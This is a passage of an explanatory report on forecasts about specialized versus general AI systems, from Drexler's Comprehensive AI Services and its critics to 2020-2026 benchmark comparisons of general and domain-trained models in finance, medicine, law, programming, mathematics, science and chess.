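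The panel found no "general purpose" AI in existence in 2016. It wrote that AI systems were specialized, and that "each application requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". On that basis, it expected "substantial increases in the future uses of AI technologies" in "similarly targeted applications", such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and treatment, and physical help for the elderly. Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, said in a statement carried by Nanowerk (2016) that "specialized AI applications will become both increasingly common and more useful by 2030".

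Stone's forecast will probably hold, but it was an easy one to make because specialized applications can spread whether or not general systems arrive, just as sales of digital cameras once grew alongside sales of PCs. The description of how developers build an application quickly became outdated. By 2023 a programmer could make a usable translator or summarizer in an afternoon by writing instructions for an existing language model. The study's third report, announced in November 2026, found that the technology "has outrun both expectations and governance", according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

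### How comprehensive AI services would work

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case for a future of many systems while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) challenged the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from how companies already develop software.

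AI systems come out of research and development, and they perform tasks, which Drexler calls services, for people or other programs. In a self-driving car, for example, one component identifies objects and passes the result to another, which plans a route around them.

AI research also consists of tasks, such as designing networks, choosing training settings and building tests. Developers can automate these one at a time, and each automated task helps them automate the next. AI can therefore speed up its own improvement without any program rewriting itself. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report, described this as removing the "self-" from recursive self-improvement.

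One of the services is developing new services. If the collection can supply whatever a client asks for, it covers the same range of tasks as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though no single service does. Drexler (2019) summarized this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, with a slogan in which the "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of the "general" in AGI.

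To match each request with the right service in the collection, Drexler proposed representing both tasks and services as lists of numbers, like the embeddings in a vector database, so that similar tasks lie close together. Each service would cover the region of tasks it handles well, and the system would send each request to the service whose region contains it. With enough services, the collection would cover nearly every task that people want done.

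Large jobs need several narrow systems, so broader systems coordinate them. Suppose a hospital asks for a leaflet in Vietnamese about a new drug. A coordinating service works out what the hospital wants, sends the drug's documentation to a medical summarizer, passes the summary to a translator and has another service compare the translation with the original. If none of the translators can handle Vietnamese medical terms, a development service gathers suitable texts, trains a new translator, tests it and adds it to the collection. Each service stops when its part is finished.

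Drexler's clearest prediction about the technology was that different services "will or readily could be developed and implemented as substantially distinct computational systems". His examples were language translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking, computer security and military strategy. The words "or readily could" make the prediction much weaker, because it could be true even if nobody built separate systems. He was more definite that the architecture of complex services would be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

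Drexler recommended that developers deliberately keep to this pattern because it is safer. They can test a fixed version of a service before releasing it, limit its time and resources, and have competing services criticize one another's work. He called the whole model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so the forecast and the recommendation need different evidence. If companies build general agents anyway, that is evidence against the forecast, but it doesn't show that the recommendation was bad advice.

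Drexler also argued in the report that a service can have a narrow job and very broad knowledge. A translation service, for example, might benefit from knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but still do nothing except translate. This argument anticipated language models better than his prediction about distinct systems did.

### Would services merge into large lumps?

Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, defended Drexler's model within weeks. He compared the fear of one all-powerful AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Economists who study why firms make some things and buy others have found that combining activities in one firm makes sense when they need close coordination or when contracts between firms are hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson expected the same pattern in AI services.

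Machine learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but Hanson thought it was a vast exaggeration to conclude that much larger systems would have little. He wrote that even the best systems at the time had a lot, and that "systems of much larger scope will need a lot more". He advised removing incentives that favor big technology firms, such as patent pools and the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

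The critics Hanson quoted predicted the next few years more accurately. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one, since deep learning had repeatedly done better when developers trained a whole system at once. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, unifying them is more efficient.

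That last point proved decisive for work with language. A translator, a legal search tool and a customer service program all have to understand sentences, so a company that trains a separate system for each job has to build that understanding three times. Language is what Hanson would call a large lump, and he had expected such lumps to be uncommon.

### Sutton's reading of the history

In March 2019, two months after Drexler's report, the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a very different conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which always helped at first. Then progress stalled, and eventually someone did much better with a simpler method and far more computing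 power.

Sutton gave four examples. In chess, attempts to capture human understanding of the game were less successful than the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, 20 years later, search and learning from self-play made earlier efforts to encode human knowledge irrelevant. In a government-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs that did more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers began by writing programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but modern networks are built with only a few general assumptions about images and learn the rest.

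Sutton's examples support his conclusion about methods, but every winning system among them was specialized. Deep Blue played only chess, and the speech recognizers only recognized speech. In the clearest case, AlphaZero, DeepMind used one method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. Sutton's essay is compatible with a world of a million narrow services, provided their makers build them by search and learning. Drexler also expected developers to use deep learning to build such services.

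Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" counts against Hanson's hopes for Cyc, which is the kind of project Sutton warned about. Its implications for language models are less clear. These models use a general method and a great deal of computation, but they also contain much of what people have already discovered, because they are trained on human writing. Sutton wanted AI that could discover things as people do, rather than AI that contained what people had already discovered.

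### How pretraining changed the costs

Between Drexler's report and Sutton's essay, OpenAI released the first paper on its language model GPT-2. OpenAI made the model using a method called pretraining, which removed much of the reason to build each system separately.

In pretraining, a developer gives the model a passage with the next word hidden and has it assign a probability to every possible word. (Real models use fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. After "The capital of France is", the penalty is 0.22 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 80%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for an enormous number of words.

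When a model learns to predict the next word, the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label examples. To predict well across chemistry textbooks, court judgments and code, the model has to learn some chemistry, law and programming, as well as the grammar they share.

The developer can then fine-tune the model for one task. Because the model already handles language, it mostly has to learn what the task requires. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so fine-tuning on ten million words takes about 1/100,000 as much computation as pretraining on a trillion.

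The idea of adapting one pretrained model to many tasks was new when Drexler wrote. In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a pretrained model that set records on 11 language tasks, but it was fine-tuned separately for each, which produced one model per task. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could often perform a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training.

In the cost model for specialists, pretraining reduced a, the cost of adapting a generalist, to almost nothing for many tasks. It also reduced F, the cost of building a specialist, because a developer could start from a pretrained model instead of from scratch. Specialists trained from scratch on a single task's data lost out, but pretraining didn't settle whether a fine-tuned specialist or an unmodified generalist would do better at a particular job. Developers have since tested that question in fields such as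 finance and medicine.

### Barnett's example

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this change was the main thing Drexler's report left out. He still agreed with much of the report, but after reading it he had expected companies to train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread gradually through the economy. He acknowledged that Drexler may not have intended this.

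His hypothetical example compares two ways of automating the economy. In the first, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the second, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | A separate system for each | One general model, adapted to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 3 | $3 trillion | $1.002 trillion |
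| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The first task costs the same to automate either way, but the hundredth costs a thousand times less with a general model. By the time society has spent $1.1 trillion, it has automated one task with narrow systems or 101 with a general model. Barnett described this as one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. He added that the lump might take some time to arrive, because generality had grown gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

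The result depends on how much of the cost the tasks can share. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, automating 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion, about half as much as building separate systems, and automation would again spread task by task. Barnett's example tasks were translation, stacking boxes and driving. Translation shares most of its requirements with other language work, but driving and stacking boxes also need sensors, machinery and physical testing, which a language model doesn't supply.

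Barnett expected some specialization to remain because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning a model for one job, a company will want to shrink it as far as it can while keeping the results acceptable, and how far that is depends on the job. A translation model might need much less computation than a model that runs a company, which would benefit from being as general as possible.

He also concluded that only a few firms would be able to afford the best foundation models, even if many companies sold services based on them. He thought most of the important AI systems would derive from a handful of foundation models, so a flaw in one could reappear in services throughout the economy.

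### Drexler's reassessment

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023. He thought its abstract model of how AI is developed and organized fitted reality "quite well", although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

He "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", and his main concession was that one general technology, the language model, could provide many different ones, including translation, summaries, conversation, answers to medical questions and code. But he concluded that "generality facilitates specialization", because developers still adapted these models to particular jobs through fine-tuning, further training or written instructions, which made them cheaper, better and more reliable.

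Drexler softened two related arguments. In the report, he had claimed that a single general agent would have to be more complex than a set of services. He now accepted that one system could contain broad functions without that extra complexity, which he said undercut the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He had also argued that general agents would offer no compelling value. He still believed this, but now thought they might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

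He stood by his other claims. Developers were using language models to generate training data and judge other models' answers, which fitted his account of automated research, and products increasingly combined several models and tools. He was less reassured about safety, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous one. He expected misuse by people to be the main threat.

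Drexler added a forecast that leading systems would use several models even for language tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in August 2025 by sending each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned longer. But both were general-purpose models, specialized by how much reasoning they did rather than by subject matter.

### Technical and organizational verdicts

Drexler's distinction between the technology and its organization is useful for scoring the other forecasts too, most of which had no deadline.

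| Forecast | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008: serious AI projects will import Cyc's knowledge | Technical | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: one AI will pull far ahead within weeks or hours | Technical | Still open |
| Stone, 2016: specialized applications will be more common and more useful by 2030 | Organizational | Still open, but on course |
| Drexler, 2019: different services will run on substantially distinct systems | Technical | Held in part |
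| Drexler, 2019: AI will speed up AI research without an agent that rewrites itself | Organizational | Held |
| Drexler, 2019: general ability will come from many coordinated services | Organizational | Held in part |
| Hanson, 2019: systems of larger scope will need much more internal structure | Technical | Held in part |

Drexler's technical claim held up worst in his specific examples. A single language model can now translate, prove theorems and look for security flaws. That covers four of his six examples, because hacking and computer security both depend on finding such flaws. Separate systems are still normal for tasks such as driving and predicting protein shapes.

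Hanson's prediction about structure is hard to judge because the answer depends on what counts as the system. The core of a language model is a stack of similar layers that developers train together, with few parts designed for a particular subject. Around that core, companies have added search engines, code interpreters, memory and programs that check the output. The complete product has a lot of structure, as Hanson expected, but its breadth comes mainly from the core.

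The claim that AI would be organized as services is the most disputed. Companies do sell AI as services, and most requests are for a defined task that ends when the customer has an answer. But many of those services are copies of the same few models in different roles. Some of Drexler's critics argue that a million identical copies are closer to one large system than to an economy of separate ones, since they share the same training and receive the same updates. Barnett replied that copies of GPT-4 didn't work together toward any goal, and that each was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described.

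The disagreement matters for Drexler's safety advice, which relied partly on services checking one another. A second copy of a model can catch some of the first copy's mistakes, especially if it sees only the finished work. But it is likely to miss errors that come from their shared training, which a separately built system might notice.

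## General language models against domain-trained ones, 2020 to 2026

A domain-trained model is a language model trained or heavily fine-tuned on the text of one field, such as finance or medicine. Anyone who pays for one is betting that the extra training will improve its performance in that field more than general models improve in the meantime. Researchers have tested this many times since 2020, usually by giving both kinds of model the same exam. The best-known domain-trained models lost their lead within about a year. Models trained on records that developers of general models can't obtain have done better, though fewer people have tested them.

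### When fine-tuned models led

GPT-3 was the first general model to come close to fine-tuned ones. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of reading and reasoning, when given 32 examples of each task in its prompt. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the full set of examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system reached 89.0. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks but scored 49.4%, no better than chance, at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

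A few months later, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) showed that a small specialist could do about as well as GPT-3 with equally few labeled examples. The specialist had 223 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 32 labeled examples per task and some unlabeled ones, and turned each task into filling in a blank. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they put a blank between the two and had the model fill it with "yes" or "no". Both models were still far behind those trained on thousands of examples.

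ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the question more pressing, because companies could now replace a set of specialized programs with one subscription. *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with the best published system on each of 25 tasks, such as detecting spam, identifying which sense of a word was meant and recognizing emotions. ChatGPT averaged 56.5% and the specialists 73.7%. On a typical task it scored about a quarter lower than the specialist, and the gap was wider on harder tasks. GPT-4, which the team tried on five tasks, nearly matched the specialist at judging whether one sentence follows from another (91.3 against 92.1) but scored far lower at labeling emotions in online comments (23.1 against 52.8).

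The true gap could be wider or narrower than these figures suggest. ChatGPT did relatively well on datasets it had probably seen during training, which inflated its scores. But some of the specialized models' lead came from learning the habits of the people who labeled the data. When experts reviewed 100 disagreements about emotions, they accepted ChatGPT's answer in 73% of cases and the original human label in 61%. They also preferred ChatGPT's answers on unhealthy conversations, but preferred the human labels on aggression and the sentiment of tweets.

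### Finance

Bloomberg, the financial data company, had a strong case for building a specialized model because it owned decades of financial documents. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy et al., 2023) describes the company's 50-billion-parameter model, trained on 363 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The model averaged 62.5 on five public financial tasks, while BLOOM, an open general model more than three times as large, averaged 54.4.

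Bloomberg published that result on March 30, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-4. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues tried GPT-4 on the same five tasks, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of posts and headlines | 75 | 88 | 87 |
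| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding the names of people, places and companies | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Calculating answers from company reports | 43 | 76 | 69 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, but small models that each did a single task were still well ahead on two. BloombergGPT was too broad to match the small models at their own tasks, and it lacked the general ability to match GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4 was somewhat unfair to BloombergGPT, because its scores came from Bloomberg's own tests, which used different prompts, and because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, a step Bloomberg had skipped. Bloomberg's forecast held against the kind of general model the company had tested, but it had already failed against the best one by the time the paper appeared.

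### Medical exams

Medicine has its own vocabulary, and errors can harm patients, so many researchers expected it to need its own models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) considers a hospital that wants to search its doctors' notes. In the paper's tests, models with 345 million parameters, trained on clinical text, substantially outperformed much larger general models that were given instructions and a few examples.

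The best-known comparison used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In May 2023, Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a medical version of its general model PaLM 2, had scored 86.5%. In November 2023, Microsoft researchers used a method called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's score to 90.2% without retraining the model, according to the follow-up paper *From Medprompt to o1* (2024).

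Medprompt works in three steps. It first finds five practice questions similar to the new one and shows them to GPT-4, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier. GPT-4 then reasons through the new question in writing. Finally, Medprompt repeats this several times with the answer options in a different order, which cancels any tendency to favor option A, and takes the most common answer. None of these steps is specific to medicine, but the practice questions came from MedQA's own training set. Microsoft thus put medical material in the prompt, while Google had trained its model on such material.

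Among smaller open models, medical versions kept their lead for longer. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), they beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on every test of clinical reasoning. But *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts on real clinical text. It attributed this partly to outdated base models and partly to training on journal articles instead of patient records.

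### The dispute over clinical tools

By 2025 many American doctors were using specialized products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which search the medical literature before answering. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested both products against three general models on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, which scores answers against physician-written criteria.

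| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The MedQA gap between OpenEvidence and Claude was small enough to be due to chance. The HealthBench gap was much larger, but OpenAI created that test, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues also acknowledged that the questions might have been in the models' training data.

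Journal reviewers objected to this possible leak, so the researchers added 100 real clinical questions. Twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and the general models won again. The published version appeared in June 2026. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). The company alleged that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stood by the study and its disclosures.

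Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) soon reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions from their own specialties, and preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five criteria. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points on accuracy and by 39 on the quality of sources.

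The questions may have favored the winner in both studies. Feng and colleagues drew theirs from OpenEvidence's users, and report that the 100 questions in the rival study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Doctors probably ask the two tools different questions. According to Spichak, Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Boston research center, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it e-mailed completed the evaluation.

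The source of the questions can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because OpenEvidence also won when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, the test on which it had done badly before. By then the systems had changed, and physicians compared answers side by side, whereas in the earlier test an AI model checked them against a list. The evidence doesn't yet show which kind of system gives doctors better answers, and neither study measured whether patients did better. It is also weak evidence about domain training, because OpenEvidence has not disclosed how its product works, and its advantage may come from its search system and sources.

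### Law

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, was an early adopter of domain-trained models. General models of the time often cited court cases that didn't exist. In 2024 OpenAI described a custom model it had trained for Harvey on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Lawyers who compared its answers with GPT-4's preferred the custom model's 97% of the time. Harvey attributed this to the custom model's answers usually being longer and more complete. Length can mislead evaluators in such tests. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer.

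In May 2025 Harvey announced that seven general models, three of them from OpenAI's competitors, now outperformed the Harvey system it had first tested on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark, less than a year before. Harvey had little reason to exaggerate the result, since it sold the losing system. That system contained more than the case-law model, so the announcement doesn't isolate the effect of custom training. Harvey began offering Anthropic's and Google's models as well as OpenAI's. It found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at drafting but struggled to prepare oral arguments because it didn't fully understand the rules on hearsay, while OpenAI's o3 prepared them well.

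### Programming

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It produced o1-ioi by giving further training in programming to o1, a general model that reasons in writing before it answers. The name refers to the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

The engineers also designed a contest strategy by hand. It split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. It then ran the programs on test inputs the model made up, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups to decide which programs to submit. At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, which put it near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

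The next general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems under the normal limit and without the hand-built strategy. It had learned some of the same techniques by itself. For difficult problems, it often wrote a simple, slow program as well as a fast one, then checked that their outputs agreed.

Further training and the contest strategy were both worthwhile while o1 was the best model available. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 reached 1673, further training raised its rating to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214. Experts at OpenAI had worked for months on these improvements, but the company's next model, o3, reached 2724.

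### Mathematics

Specialized systems also led in mathematics until 2024. That year Google DeepMind entered two systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. One solution took three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

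At the 2025 mathematical olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, though Google had prepared Gemini with a collection of good solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The 2025 result is clearer evidence for general models, because a company can build a lot of specialized machinery into an olympiad system.

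On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 16 years to read at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

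Lean, the specialized system, made the proof trustworthy. It accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it, and the part of the program that checks each step is small enough for experts to inspect. Readers therefore don't have to trust Claude or follow every step of its proof. People still have to read the definitions, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Lean doesn't supply ideas, but its error messages help a model search for a proof by showing which step failed. General models have overtaken specialists at finding proofs, which has made a specialized proof checker more valuable.

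### Science

In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science-specialized ones 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9%.

Han and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't separate specialization from differences in size, training or settings. All four specialists came from one family, Intern, and one was a preview version with only 35 billion parameters. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models tested. However, the scoring worked against the general models in one way, because it counted every refusal as wrong and Claude refused some questions about viruses and other pathogens.

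One of the four specialists was Intern-S1-Pro, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its makers describe it as a generalist that can specialize, and it also does well on mathematics and programming tests. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares it with a smaller specialist on 21 biology tasks, such as predicting a protein's stability from its sequence. Both models were trained on the same biological data, although the team had reworded it more fluently for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 and the smaller specialist 39.2.

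The broader model, Intern-S1-Pro, won 17 of the 21 tasks, but its average lead falls from 13 points to about 8 when two of them are excluded. It was also much larger, so the test shows that a large, broad model can make better use of the same data, but not how much of the gain came from breadth.

The same paper shows how much the training data mattered. On this set of biology tasks, general models that hadn't trained on the data did very badly, with GPT-5.2 scoring 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. The small specialist easily beat these much more capable models and lost only to a broad model trained on the same data.

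### What the comparisons confound

Few of these tests compared models that differed only in domain training. The most common other difference is size, since the leading general models are usually much larger than the specialists. *LiveMedBench* (2026) concludes that general models consistently outperform medical ones, because GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. But Baichuan M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, did better than two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

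Release dates and base models also affect comparisons between general and domain-trained models. A medical model released in 2025 may use a base model from 2023, so comparing it with the latest general model measures two years of general progress as well as the effect of medical training. The comparison between Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 was also flawed in this way, because the two systems came from different companies and had different base models.

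Test leakage alone can produce a gap between models. A model that would get 80% of unfamiliar questions right will score 86% if it saw 30% of the test during training and remembers all of those answers. That six-point gain is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MedQA. Leakage can favor either side, because the web data used to train general models may include leaked questions, and makers of medical models often fine-tune them on exam questions.

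When Han and colleagues let 11 models search the web, and let most of them run code too, all 11 improved. Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5% without any training, a gain equal to nearly three-quarters of the gap between the general and specialized groups.

### Fine-tuning the same model

The most direct comparison is between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. The copy usually scores higher on the tasks it was trained for. In 2025 Google reported that its general model Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 74.9% on MedQA, while MedGemma, the medical version of the same size, scored 87.7%. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a further-trained version of o1, also improved on the original, but by less.

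Such gains don't always carry over to real work. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on decisions from real clinical records, such as which procedure a patient needed. Several medical models that had improved on exams, including the smallest MedGemma, did worse than the general models they were built from. The survey attributes the drop to training data that consisted largely of exam questions and artificial cases.

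How the models rank also depends on the type of question. In *Medmarks* (2026), the medical model Baichuan M3 ranked third on open-ended tasks, ahead of Qwen3 235B, a general model with the same number of parameters. But it ranked eighth on tasks with a single checkable answer, just behind Qwen3.

The strongest recent case for specialization comes from hospital records. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They tested the models on five prediction tasks, including whether a patient would return within 30 days and whether an insurer would deny a claim. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialized models did poorly on four of the five. After the same fine-tuning,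 a specialized model with one billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times larger.

Oermann was the senior researcher on both this study and the one that found general models better than clinical tools, and the two appeared within weeks of each other. Their findings are compatible because medical exams test knowledge from textbooks and journals, which general models are trained on. Predicting which patients will return to a particular hospital depends on patterns in records that few outsiders have seen.

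### Why the next general release can overtake a specialist

The catch-up formula for specialists applies to fine-tuned models too, with error rates in place of speed. If fine-tuning removes a share d of a model's errors and each new general release removes a share g of the errors that remain, the general model draws level after

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − g) releases.

MedGemma's error rate on MedQA was 12.3%, about 51% lower than Gemma 3's 25.1%. If a new general model were released every six months and each removed 30% of the remaining errors, the general model would catch up after two releases, or one year. Harvey's system kept its lead for roughly that long.

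Developers of a specialized model can respond by fine-tuning the new base model. Google's first Med-PaLM scored about 67% on MedQA in December 2022, and the version built on PaLM 2 reached 86.5% five months later. But each rebuild requires more training and testing, and hospitals may need to approve the new version. Developers of the strongest general models also don't release the weights, so outsiders can fine-tune those models only if the developer offers it as a service. Otherwise they have to start from an open model that is some months behind.

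The benefit of fine-tuning may also shrink with each release. Developers of general models train on the same textbooks, journals and court decisions, and they hire specialists to write questions and grade answers, so a new base model already contains much of what fine-tuning used to add. GPT-5 answered 96% of MedQA questions correctly, so a medical version could gain at most four points on that test.

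Private data is harder for developers of general models to get. A new model won't have been trained on NYU Langone's records unless the hospital shares them, so fine-tuning on those records should remain useful even as general models improve. The hospital would still do best to fine-tune a recent model, because a new general model could be enough of an improvement to beat an old one fine-tuned on the records.

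## Narrow systems that kept their lead, 2016 to 2026

Some specialized systems have kept their lead without private data to protect it. In chess, protein structure prediction, hurricane forecasting and driving, the leading systems are still ones that engineers built for the task. Chess engines have played against general language models, but hurricane models compete mainly with older weather models and human forecasters, and driverless cars with human drivers. A driverless car that crashes less often than people do is a successful specialized system, but its record can't show how well a general model would drive.

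### Chess

Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, is a free program that runs on an ordinary phone. It chooses a move by trying possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a small neural network. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about 1.8 billion positions (35<sup>6</sup>).

A method called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of that work. Suppose Stockfish has found one move that keeps the game level. It then tries a knight move and finds a reply that captures its queen for nothing. It can reject the knight move without examining the other 34 replies, because the move is already worse than the first one. If the program always tried the best moves first, it would score about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion.

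Because the rules of chess are exact, a program can generate future positions without error and with very little computation. Stockfish evaluates millions of them a second, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. A language model has to write out its analysis a word at a time, so it examines far fewer positions and sometimes makes mistakes about where the pieces are.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) shows the size of the gap by rating two general models alongside Queen, the paper's own chess-trained language model. Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela, and Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) highlights the ratings of Queen's two halves.

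| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Stockfish, limited to 3,000 positions | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Stockfish, limited to 1,000 positions | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen's language model without the Leela network | 514 |

Even when Stockfish is limited to searching 1,000 positions, which takes a thousandth of a second at a million positions a second, its rating implies that it would take about 91% of the points against Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 a game. Google and OpenAI now have stronger models, so the current gap may be smaller.

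General models have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (December 2025), only one tested model, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average chess.com user, who is rated 611. The rating scales differ, so progress since then is hard to measure exactly, but a rating of 2201 is the level of a strong amateur.

General models differ much more in chess strength than in their other abilities. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten leading models play one another at chess without tools. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. On a scale that sets the weakest model at zero, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 236, although the two were close rivals at most other work.

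Differences in training probably explain much of that variation. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a Llama model, with the design of an ordinary language model, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. A company could therefore make its general model much better at chess, but it would have little commercial reason to, since Stockfish is free.

Google, which runs Game Arena, wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialized engines "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". That remains true, though Google hopes general models will eventually play better than anything does today.

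### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes far more accurately than any earlier program. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 at CASP, a biennial test in which programs predict structures before the organizers publish them.

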